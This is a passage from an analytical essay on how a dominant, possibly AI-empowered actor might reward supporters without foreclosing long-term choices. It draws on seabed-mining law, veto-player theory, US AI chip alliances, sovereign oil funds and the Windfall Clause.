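Deep-sea mining is a test case for what happens when someone thinks they are losing too much by waiting. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, makes the seabed beyond national waters the *common heritage of humankind*. No state can own any of it, all mining there must benefit humanity as a whole, and states must share the proceeds fairly. The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, controls the mining. Miners mainly want the potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. These grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so nobody can replace them once they are mined.

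Powerful countries have already revised this bargain once. In 1980, during the negotiations, the United States passed a law to license its own companies. France, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan followed with similar laws, and the group agreed to recognise one another's licences. Derrig and Hassanali (2025), in *Understanding Executive Order 14285*, argue that this arrangement could have worked because those countries were likely to control most of the technology. In 1994 other states agreed to weaken the sharing rules, for instance by dropping a requirement to transfer technology to developing countries. Most of the group then joined the convention, but the United States Senate never approved it.

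Between 2000 and 2012 the Authority adopted rules for exploration, but it still hasn't finished its *mining code*, which would allow commercial extraction. At its July 2026 meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), members were still arguing about environmental costs, monopolies and the rights of coastal states. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause until scientists knew more. Others complained about the delay, and many contractors had slowed their exploration because they had no extraction rules to plan around. One delegate warned that mining might bring in little money to share.

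President Donald Trump told officials in *Executive Order 14285* (2025) to speed up licences for American companies under the 1980 law, including in international waters. Derrig and Hassanali write that these passages seem to have followed lobbying by The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose American subsidiary applied within days. Another subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources, holds an exploration contract with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru. Greenpeace told the July meeting that data collected under the Authority's contracts had been used in the American application. If so, the company used the Authority's system to prepare for mining outside it.

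By the summer of 2026, the United States had not permitted commercial seabed mining in international waters. In July, *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, a page from NOAA, which decides on applications, listed no commercial permits and only two exploration licences, both issued to Lockheed Martin in 1984. NOAA later certified The Metals Company's exploration application, an intermediate step, and conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). On 4 December a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced that NOAA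 had found its exploration application fully compliant.

The exploration leases the government awarded in November are a separate matter because they cover American waters. According to Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, a company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

The legal case against American mining in international waters is fairly strong. Derrig and Hassanali argue that the common heritage rule may bind even countries outside the convention, and that the United States, having signed the 1994 agreement, shouldn't defeat its purpose. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that countries have a duty to prevent pollution no matter who owns the nodules, because clouds of sediment will drift out of any licensed area. But probably no court can hear a case against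 the United States, and in July the Authority's members couldn't even agree to ask a tribunal for an advisory opinion.

Other countries' refusal to recognise a licence may be more effective. The countries that once recognised American licences have mostly joined the convention, so a company might struggle to borrow money or to sell nodules that other governments regard as taken illegally. A dominant actor's favoured supporter would have less to fear, because the actor could buy the minerals itself and protect the mine.

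The common heritage rule has kept commercial miners off the international seabed for more than thirty years, but for most of that time mining wasn't worth the cost, so its record is weak evidence that a ban on settling space would survive once settlement became profitable. Such a ban would probably be easier to agree on before anyone had built the ships.

### Why vetoes protect bad decisions too

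A dominant actor might try to make waiting more secure by giving its partners a veto. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their goals diverge.

Suppose three partners must all agree on what share of the star systems to hand out now. One wants to hand out 20 percent, another 40 percent and another 60 percent, and each prefers shares closer to its own choice. If nothing has been handed out yet, all three would accept any share below 40 percent. Their vetoes wouldn't keep the reserve intact, because each partner wants to hand out some of it.

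If a partner that wants to hand out nothing joins, it will veto every proposal, so the whole reserve is safe. But a war scare might persuade this partner to agree to 40 percent. If it regretted this a year later, it couldn't get the decision reversed, because two of the others would veto any reduction. The partners would be unable to change any share between 0 and 60 percent once they had reached it.

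Adding a fifth partner that wanted 30 percent would change nothing, since its preference falls between those of the others. An actor could therefore have a hundred allies with vetoes and gain no protection from them unless at least one wanted to wait. The outcome also depends on who has the right to make proposals. In the example with three partners, the one that wants 60 percent would propose just under 40, the one that wants 20 would propose 20, and the others would accept either proposal.

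Tsebelis tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in Western Europe between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose coalition partners were further apart ideologically passed fewer important laws, which fits the lower rate at which coalition parties keep their election pledges. This evidence comes from ordinary laws in democracies, which can later be amended, and bargaining over a permanent distribution of resources might be much harder.

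The Seabed Authority has a strong version of this rule. Its 36-member council needs consensus both to adopt the mining code and to amend it. A single member that wants to wait can therefore block the code. But if the council adopted a code that set royalties too low, a single member that profited from the low royalties could block the correction.

The 1991 ban on Antarctic mining is similar. From 2048, any of the countries that make decisions under the treaty can ask for a conference to review the ban, but a change can take effect only if every country that had a vote in 1991 ratifies it. However, if the conference adopts a change and it hasn't taken effect within three years, a country can announce that it is leaving the agreement.

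A veto also doesn't stop anyone who can go ahead alone. The United States isn't a member of the Seabed Authority, so the council's consensus rule doesn't stop it. If a dominant actor granted its allies vetoes, the allies would need a way to enforce them, as members of Myerson's court would. Alternatively, the actor could require unanimity for permanent grants but only a simple majority to cancel or suspend them. That would favour waiting, though supporters would know their rewards were less secure and might ask for more.

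### What AI agreements promise allies

No government has yet promised its allies a share of what a dominant AI might win. But the United States has begun to offer its allies chips, data centres and places in its supply chains.

In May 2025 the United States announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates to build a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The UAE agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large. That November the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

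The firm commitment is much smaller than what was announced. The export authorisation covers a stated number of chips, while the full 5 gigawatts would need many further approvals that a later administration could refuse. Neither deal sets out who would control the most powerful models or share in the wealth they created.

Chips are also a fairly reversible reward at present. They fall behind newer chips within a few years, so a partner that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep asking for more. This could change if AI became powerful enough that a partner no longer needed the latest chips. The United States would find it very hard to take back a data centre in Abu Dhabi that held a copy of such a system, whatever the terms of the export licence.

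Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, is broader but less specific. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* records that Qatar and the UAE joined next. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The declaration is a framework for cooperation on minerals, energy, chips and factories. When the EU signed in June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) described the EU's commitment as working with partners on AI and supply chain security. That description does not specify how much any member will invest or what it will receive.

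Some projects are more concrete. When the Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026, the United States announced plans for a 16.2-square-kilometre economic security zone there, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. The new ally would provide land rather than receive it. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in June the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance and announced Pax Pass, a scheme to help AI supplies cross borders.

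A separate statement on AI policy from the same month, which 35 countries had signed by August, may be the document most relevant to a long reflection. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Such a declaration is easy to abandon, but through policy feedback it could give companies that relied on it a reason to oppose a slower pace.

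In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports plans for a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but adds that it is unclear who will pay for them and monitor the results.

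These agreements settle very little compared with the Treaty of London. No partner gets territory, a permanent share of revenue or a veto over American decisions, so the United States could still leave most long-term questions open. But Italy got such detailed promises because Britain, France and Russia badly needed another army in the spring of 1915. If the United States came to need the Gulf's electricity or Japan's chipmaking equipment just as urgently to stay ahead in AI, those countries could ask for much more than a place in a working group.

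## Whether supporters can be paid while most resources stay uncommitted

If AI made the actor rich enough, satisfying even an ally it can't do without might take only a small share of its resources. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument about early rewards. Someone can accept that the actor needs supporters who won't wait and still think that paying them would use up almost nothing that matters.

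### The abundance argument

Suppose a dominant actor has a million supporters and gives each of them $100 million a year. That costs $100 trillion a year, nearly as much as the whole world produces today. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, the same payments would take about 0.1 percent of output. If supporters want nothing beyond their $100 million, a challenger couldn't win them over by offering ten times as much.

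Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses a more general version of this question. People usually benefit less from each additional thing they buy for themselves, but they can spend far more on their moral aims before the benefit of further spending declines. Very rich people might therefore spend nearly all their extra wealth on moral aims, even if they cared about them only a little. Groups with different aims could also trade. If most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life and a small group wants as much happiness as possible in the universe, the majority could take the Milky Way and the small group every other reachable galaxy, giving both almost everything they wanted.

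Trade could also deal with differences in patience. To a supporter who discounts the future by a tenth each year, a right to a million units of resources in a century is worth about 27 units today. A patient actor could buy that right from her for 30 units, leaving them both better off. She would get her reward at once, and the actor would regain the million future units for very little.

Saving leads to a similar result more slowly. The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient members of a society would end up owning all its capital. Becker showed in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) that this happens in a standard growth model. Mitra and Sorger proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that the most patient household owns everything after a finite time if nobody can borrow. As a rough illustration, suppose two people start with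 equal fortunes that earn 5 percent a year. One spends 8 percent of his fortune a year and the other spends 2 percent. After a century, the patient one owns 99.75 percent of their combined wealth.

Bouché and Pakhnin found in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient people may keep some capital too when new people keep arriving. These models assume secure property, which is a bigger problem for a dominant actor. The voracity effect suggests that patient people have little reason to save what others can take. Forethought also warns that patient people may not have time to accumulate much if the most important decisions are made soon and then persist.

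Selling claims to distant resources immediately would avoid the shortage of time, but the claims would tend to go to patient buyers, who aren't necessarily wise. For example, a religious movement that wanted to convert every galaxy would be extremely patient, but it might have no interest in reflecting on whether to do so.

### Wants that grow, compete or apply to everyone

The abundance argument works only if supporters can reach a point where they have enough. Forethought offers some discouraging evidence from today's billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return after inflation, they could give away $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income.

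This is weak evidence about what satisfies people, because most billionaires don't spend the other 94 percent on themselves either. Many are founders who keep their shares to control a company, and some plan to give the money away when they die. If control is the main reason, that's a problem for an actor that wants to keep the future open, because control is what it should be most reluctant to give away.

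Some people might want unlimited resources. Forethought's examples include someone who collects galaxies for their own sake and someone who wants thousands of blissful copies of himself. An actor with many possible supporters could choose people with more modest tastes, but not if it needed a particular person who wanted unlimited resources, such as a galaxy collector who was the only engineer who understood its weapons.

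Supporters may also compete for status. If two generals each want more galaxies than the other, no number of galaxies will satisfy both, so the actor might as well reward them with something that uses fewer resources, such as titles. From 1611 James I of England sold a new hereditary title, the baronetcy, for £1,095. Creating it cost him nothing, but he sold so many that the price fell to a few hundred pounds within about ten years. Titles are probably among the safest rewards an actor could offer, provided that it kept them scarce and its generals weren't really competing for command of the army.

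Abundance helps least with ideological demands, because some of them apply to everyone. A supporter who wants to live under his own religion's laws needs perhaps one planet. If another wants nobody anywhere to create conscious machines, granting his demand would take no territory but would restrict what may happen on every planet. Forethought makes a similar point about majority rule, under which the majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values enormously.

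Two groups with different values can sometimes find an arrangement that suits both. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings with plenty of each. Two groups that each insist everyone worship their own god have no such compromise, even if their outlooks are otherwise almost identical.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought points out that many people would currently settle for goods that they soon have enough of, such as health and comfort. Once they are very rich, they may be left wanting things they can never get enough of. This is a reason for an actor to settle with its supporters early, while they are easier to satisfy. But that is also when it needs them most, so they could hold out for much more than comfort. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

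### What it costs to close off a choice

So far the abundance argument has covered how much supporters would take, but it also matters whether rewarding them would prevent anyone from changing course later. The relevant economic concept is *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about wild land. A government that lets someone build on a wilderness can't get the wilderness back, but if it waits, it can still build later, when it knows more about what the wilderness is worth. A planner who overlooks the chance to learn will therefore build too readily. The argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but it does require uncertainty, a step that nobody can undo, and some prospect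 of learning more.

Suppose an actor can put all its resources to one of two uses, one worth 100 and the other 20, and has no idea which is which. If it commits now, it gets 60 on average. If reflection would identify the better use, waiting gets it 100, before subtracting any losses from delay. Committing everything now therefore loses 40 on average.

Delay would put only a tiny fraction of distant galaxies out of reach. Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that we lose access to about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year as the universe expands. The harms to people from delay are much larger, but early medical programmes would reduce most of them.

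With the same numbers, giving away 1 percent of the resources loses 1 percent of 40, or 0.4. A reward that takes no resources but has a 10 percent chance of blocking every later revision has an expected loss of 10 percent of 40, or 4.

| Reward | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of resources | 0.4 |
| 9 percent of resources | 3.6 |
| One privilege with a 10 percent chance of blocking all revision | 4 |
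| Fifty privileges, each with a separate 1 percent chance of doing so | about 16 |
| All resources | 40 |

In this example, the actor would do better to give away 9 percent of everything than to grant a single risky veto. Small risks also add up. If fifty supporters each received a privilege that looked harmless, such as a private copy of a powerful AI model, those privileges together would have a roughly 40 percent chance of ending the reflection.

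The figures are invented, and the reflection might not work. If it had only a one-in-four chance of finding the better use, the expected gain from waiting would be 10 instead of 40. Every loss in the table would be a quarter as large, but their order would stay the same. The example also gives each percent of the resources equal value, which may be wrong, because a percent that included the Earth would matter more than a percent of empty galaxies.

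So an actor should offer its supporters plenty of wealth and very little power over later decisions. But supporters who distrust the actor would rather have a veto over those decisions, and the actor can't solve this by promising more wealth. Suppose an engineer has no use for more than 100 units and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance she will be paid. A promise of 10,000 units is then worth no more to her than a promise of 100. A bigger promise therefore does less to make up for distrust when supporters are easier to satisfy.

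The actor could pay her the 100 units immediately, which it could easily afford. It would then have to trust her to keep working.

### Three oil funds

Governments have faced a smaller version of this problem when they wanted to save some of their oil revenue and voters or allies wanted it sooner.

Norway puts all of the state's net oil income into a fund, and only parliament can authorise withdrawals. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline of spending about as much as the fund is expected to earn after inflation, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. The assumed return was 4 percent until 2017, when it was lowered to 3 percent. NewsinEnglish.no noted that the finance minister who proposed the lower figure came from a party that had for years wanted to spend more of the money. By then the fund was so large that her government could withdraw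 more than any previous government and still stay under the new limit.

The rule has protected the fund very well, but it hasn't stopped Norway from coming to depend on the fund's money. According to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, yearly spending from the fund rose by 41 percent between 2024 and the 2026 budget, from 410 billion to 579 billion kroner, but only from 2.6 to 2.8 percent of the fund's value. The money now covers more than a quarter of the national budget, so a long fall in share prices would force painful choices. The IMF (2025) concluded that the rule had served Norway well but that the country needed better ways to deal with rising spending. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026) reported that the government has proposed withdrawing 608 billion kroner in 2027 from a fund worth $2.3 trillion.

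A dominant actor could copy Norway only if its reserve produced income. Unsettled galaxies, unlike shares, produce no income while their owner waits.

In 1976 Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and forbids the government to spend the principal. Jay Hammond, the governor, wanted the fund to pay a yearly dividend, partly because he expected people who received one to defend the fund against politicians. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 for each resident.

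Hammond was largely right. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. But the dividend turned out to be easier to cut than the principal. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, reducing it to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators could set the dividend through the ordinary budget, regardless of the old formula. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising much larger payments, and Alaskans have argued almost every year since about how to divide the money between dividends and public services. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* gives the 2025 dividend as $1,000, the same as in 1982 but worth about 70 percent less after inflation.

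Chad relied on an outside institution, the World Bank. It needed a pipeline through Cameroon to export its oil, and the companies involved would not build it without the Bank's support. In return for that support, Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved 10 percent of its direct oil revenue for future generations and most of the rest for areas such as schools, health and roads. The money passed through an account in London, and a committee that included members of civil society had to approve the spending.

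Chad's oil began to flow in 2003. By the end of 2005 President Idriss Déby faced rebels in the east and was short of money to pay his officials and soldiers. Parliament voted to abolish the fund for future generations and to add security to the list of priorities, and Déby signed the change into law in January 2006. The fund held only about $36 million. The World Bank suspended its loans and had the London account frozen. Déby threatened to stop the oil, and the two sides reached a compromise that did not bring back the fund. In 2008 Chad repaid the Bank early and ended the arrangement.

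| Fund | Main rule | Approximate size | Who could change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Spend the expected return, now 3 percent a year | $2.3 trillion | A majority in parliament |
| Alaska | Never spend the principal | $89 billion | Voters and two-thirds of the legislature for the principal, but legislators and the governor for the dividend |
| Chad | Save 10 percent of direct oil revenue | $36 million when abolished | A parliament loyal to the president |

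Chad's experience is the closest of the three to a dominant actor's, because a ruler who feared for his position spent money reserved for the distant future on staying in power. The Bank's best threat had been to block the pipeline's construction, which it could no longer do once the oil was flowing. But it would be unfair to blame only the ruler, because Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, and some economists doubted that people so poor should be saving for descendants who would probably be richer.

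The three countries differ in so many ways that their rules alone can't explain the outcomes. Norway was already rich and well governed, so it may have needed its rule least. Still, in both places where the fund lasted, a large part of the public had a reason to protect it and the power to do so, while few people in Chad had either.

### Promises to pay later

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to bind AI companies before any of them becomes enormously rich. A company would sign a contract to donate part of its profits if they reached an unprecedented share of world output. In the illustrative version, it would give nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of everything above that.

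A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would give away about a tenth of them, and a dominant actor with profits equal to half of world output would give away about 44 percent. Its owners would always keep more than half, which would reward supporters generously but leave little in reserve. The contract also leaves the company in control of the AI, an issue O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately set aside.

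Impatience makes the proposal easier to accept. An investor who discounts the future by a tenth each year values a dollar due in thirty years at about 4 cents, so a company can promise away distant profits without upsetting its shareholders much. Similarly, impatient supporters of a dominant actor might readily give up their share of the far future if the actor asked them early. The promise becomes more expensive as the windfall gets closer, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies should sign soon.

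The company that signed would be the one most able to break the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues have reasonable answers to the ordinary ways of evading it. For example, a company would gain little by selling its AI to a buyer that hadn't signed, because the proceeds would count as profit. They have less to say about a company powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges and legislators. They suggest, among other things, giving the recipients any AI that would help the company in court, but that wouldn't help if the company ignored the verdict.

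Later proposals focus more on the public and governments. The Future of Life Institute describes a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would have a share, and notes that even the most profitable company is still hundreds of billions of dollars short of earning 1 percent of world output. An organisation also called the Windfall Trust has since published a policy guide for governments, described in its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

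In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders went further, proposing a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would give a public fund half of every large American AI company. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reported that the fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and spend on priorities such as housing and health care, and that the bill was unlikely to become law. A tax doesn't require the companies' consent, but the fund would start paying today's voters, who might defend their dividend as Alaskans have. It would therefore do more to share the wealth than to leave its use undecided.

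A cap on what supporters can receive has a different weakness. The people who hold the reserve and the people whose claims are capped can agree to remove the cap, as with OpenAI's profit cap. To prevent this, the actor would have to give someone else a veto, ideally someone who would gain nothing from the cap's removal.

A dominant actor could also lend assets to its supporters instead of giving them away. Unlike the expiring American tax cuts, a lease has an owner who wants the property back, though the owner must be strong enough to reclaim it. Britain leased most of Hong Kong's land from China in 1898 for 99 years. By the time the lease ran out in 1997, China had become far stronger, and Britain handed over the whole colony, including the parts that China had given up permanently. A dominant actor could lease star systems to its supporters, but it would have to stay stronger than the tenants.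 If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks they may be, a tenant who had spent fifty years fortifying one could refuse to give it back.

The actor could also give each supporter a tradable right to some fraction of whatever the reflection eventually allowed people to own. This would leave the use of the resources undecided, and a supporter who didn't want to wait could sell her right. The buyer would know about the delay and pay less, so he would have less cause to complain than a pension fund that bought ordinary shares and then learned that the company meant to wait.

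A supporter with a claim on the reserve would complain if the wait got longer. At a discount rate of 5 percent, delaying payment by another fifty years cuts the value of a claim to about 9 percent of what it was. The actor could compensate holders by increasing their claims by 5 percent a year, but not for long if the reserve isn't growing. Claims to 0.1 percent of a fixed reserve would grow to 13 percent of it in a century and exceed the whole reserve after about 142 years. Without compensation, holders would have reason to push for an early end to the reflection and for loose rules about what they could do with their property. The claims would also determine how the resources were divided, even if they left open what the resources were for.

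All of these devices need someone to enforce them. Chad had an outside enforcer in the World Bank, which it defied, but a dominant actor by definition has no outsider strong enough to hold it to anything. Enforcement would have to come from inside, perhaps from a court like Myerson's or from AI systems built to carry out the agreement. Forethought expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. These would largely solve the commitment problem, so supporters could accept money instead of a veto. But nobody could correct terms that turned out to be bad, so the actor would want to use these contracts only for limited sums and never for rules about what everyone else may do.

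### Dividing the future among many people

The actor might also do more good by giving most of its resources to a great many people than by keeping them while it reflected. Forethought argues that concentrated power is dangerous partly because the few people who have it may not include anyone who holds the right moral view or would reach it on reflection.

Suppose one person in a thousand would find the right view and act on it. A lone ruler has a 0.1 percent chance of being such a person. If the ruler divided everything among a thousand people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them would be such a person is 63 percent.

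How much sharing helps depends on what the right moral view requires. If a thousandth of all resources would satisfy it, sharing raises its chance of success from 0.1 percent to 63 percent. If every additional galaxy matters as much as the last, sharing makes no difference on average, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of everything is worth the same as a thousandth of everything for certain. Trade could then improve on that thousandth, though Forethought doubts it would help much if many other owners also wanted as many galaxies as possible.

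A ruler who reflected sincerely might have better odds than 0.1 percent. Some readers of Forethought's drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it, but Forethought is sceptical. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that a ruler who learned them wouldn't want to act on them, and if there are none, there is no particular reason to expect one person's reflection to end where anyone else's would. This argument against relying on one ruler seems persuasive, but it is weaker against a process of reflection in which many people can argue with the ruler. The thousand owners could also reflect.

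Sharing only with supporters would protect a narrower range of values than sharing widely, because supporters would hardly be a random sample. A thousand engineers, investors and officials with similar backgrounds might provide no more variety than fifty people chosen at random. If each randomly chosen person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the right view, the chance that at least one of the thousand supporters would find it would then be about 5 percent, compared with 63 percent for a thousand people chosen at random. To protect a wide range of values, the actor would have to include the public, and its supporters might resent getting no more than everyone else.

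Having many owners also lets them threaten each other. In Forethought's example, someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. If owners carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that everyone else did. A single ruler would have no other owners to threaten, but no one could stop him from mistreating animals.

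A full division would be as irreversible as a grant to a few generals, and it would rule out some views, such as the view that nobody should own a galaxy. The actor could start by dividing only a small part. Dividing 1 percent of everything equally among all living people would lose 0.4 in the earlier example, as long as the shares gave nobody power over the remainder. A group made up of one in every thousand people would then together hold a hundred-thousandth of the total, which could still be tens of thousands of galaxies.
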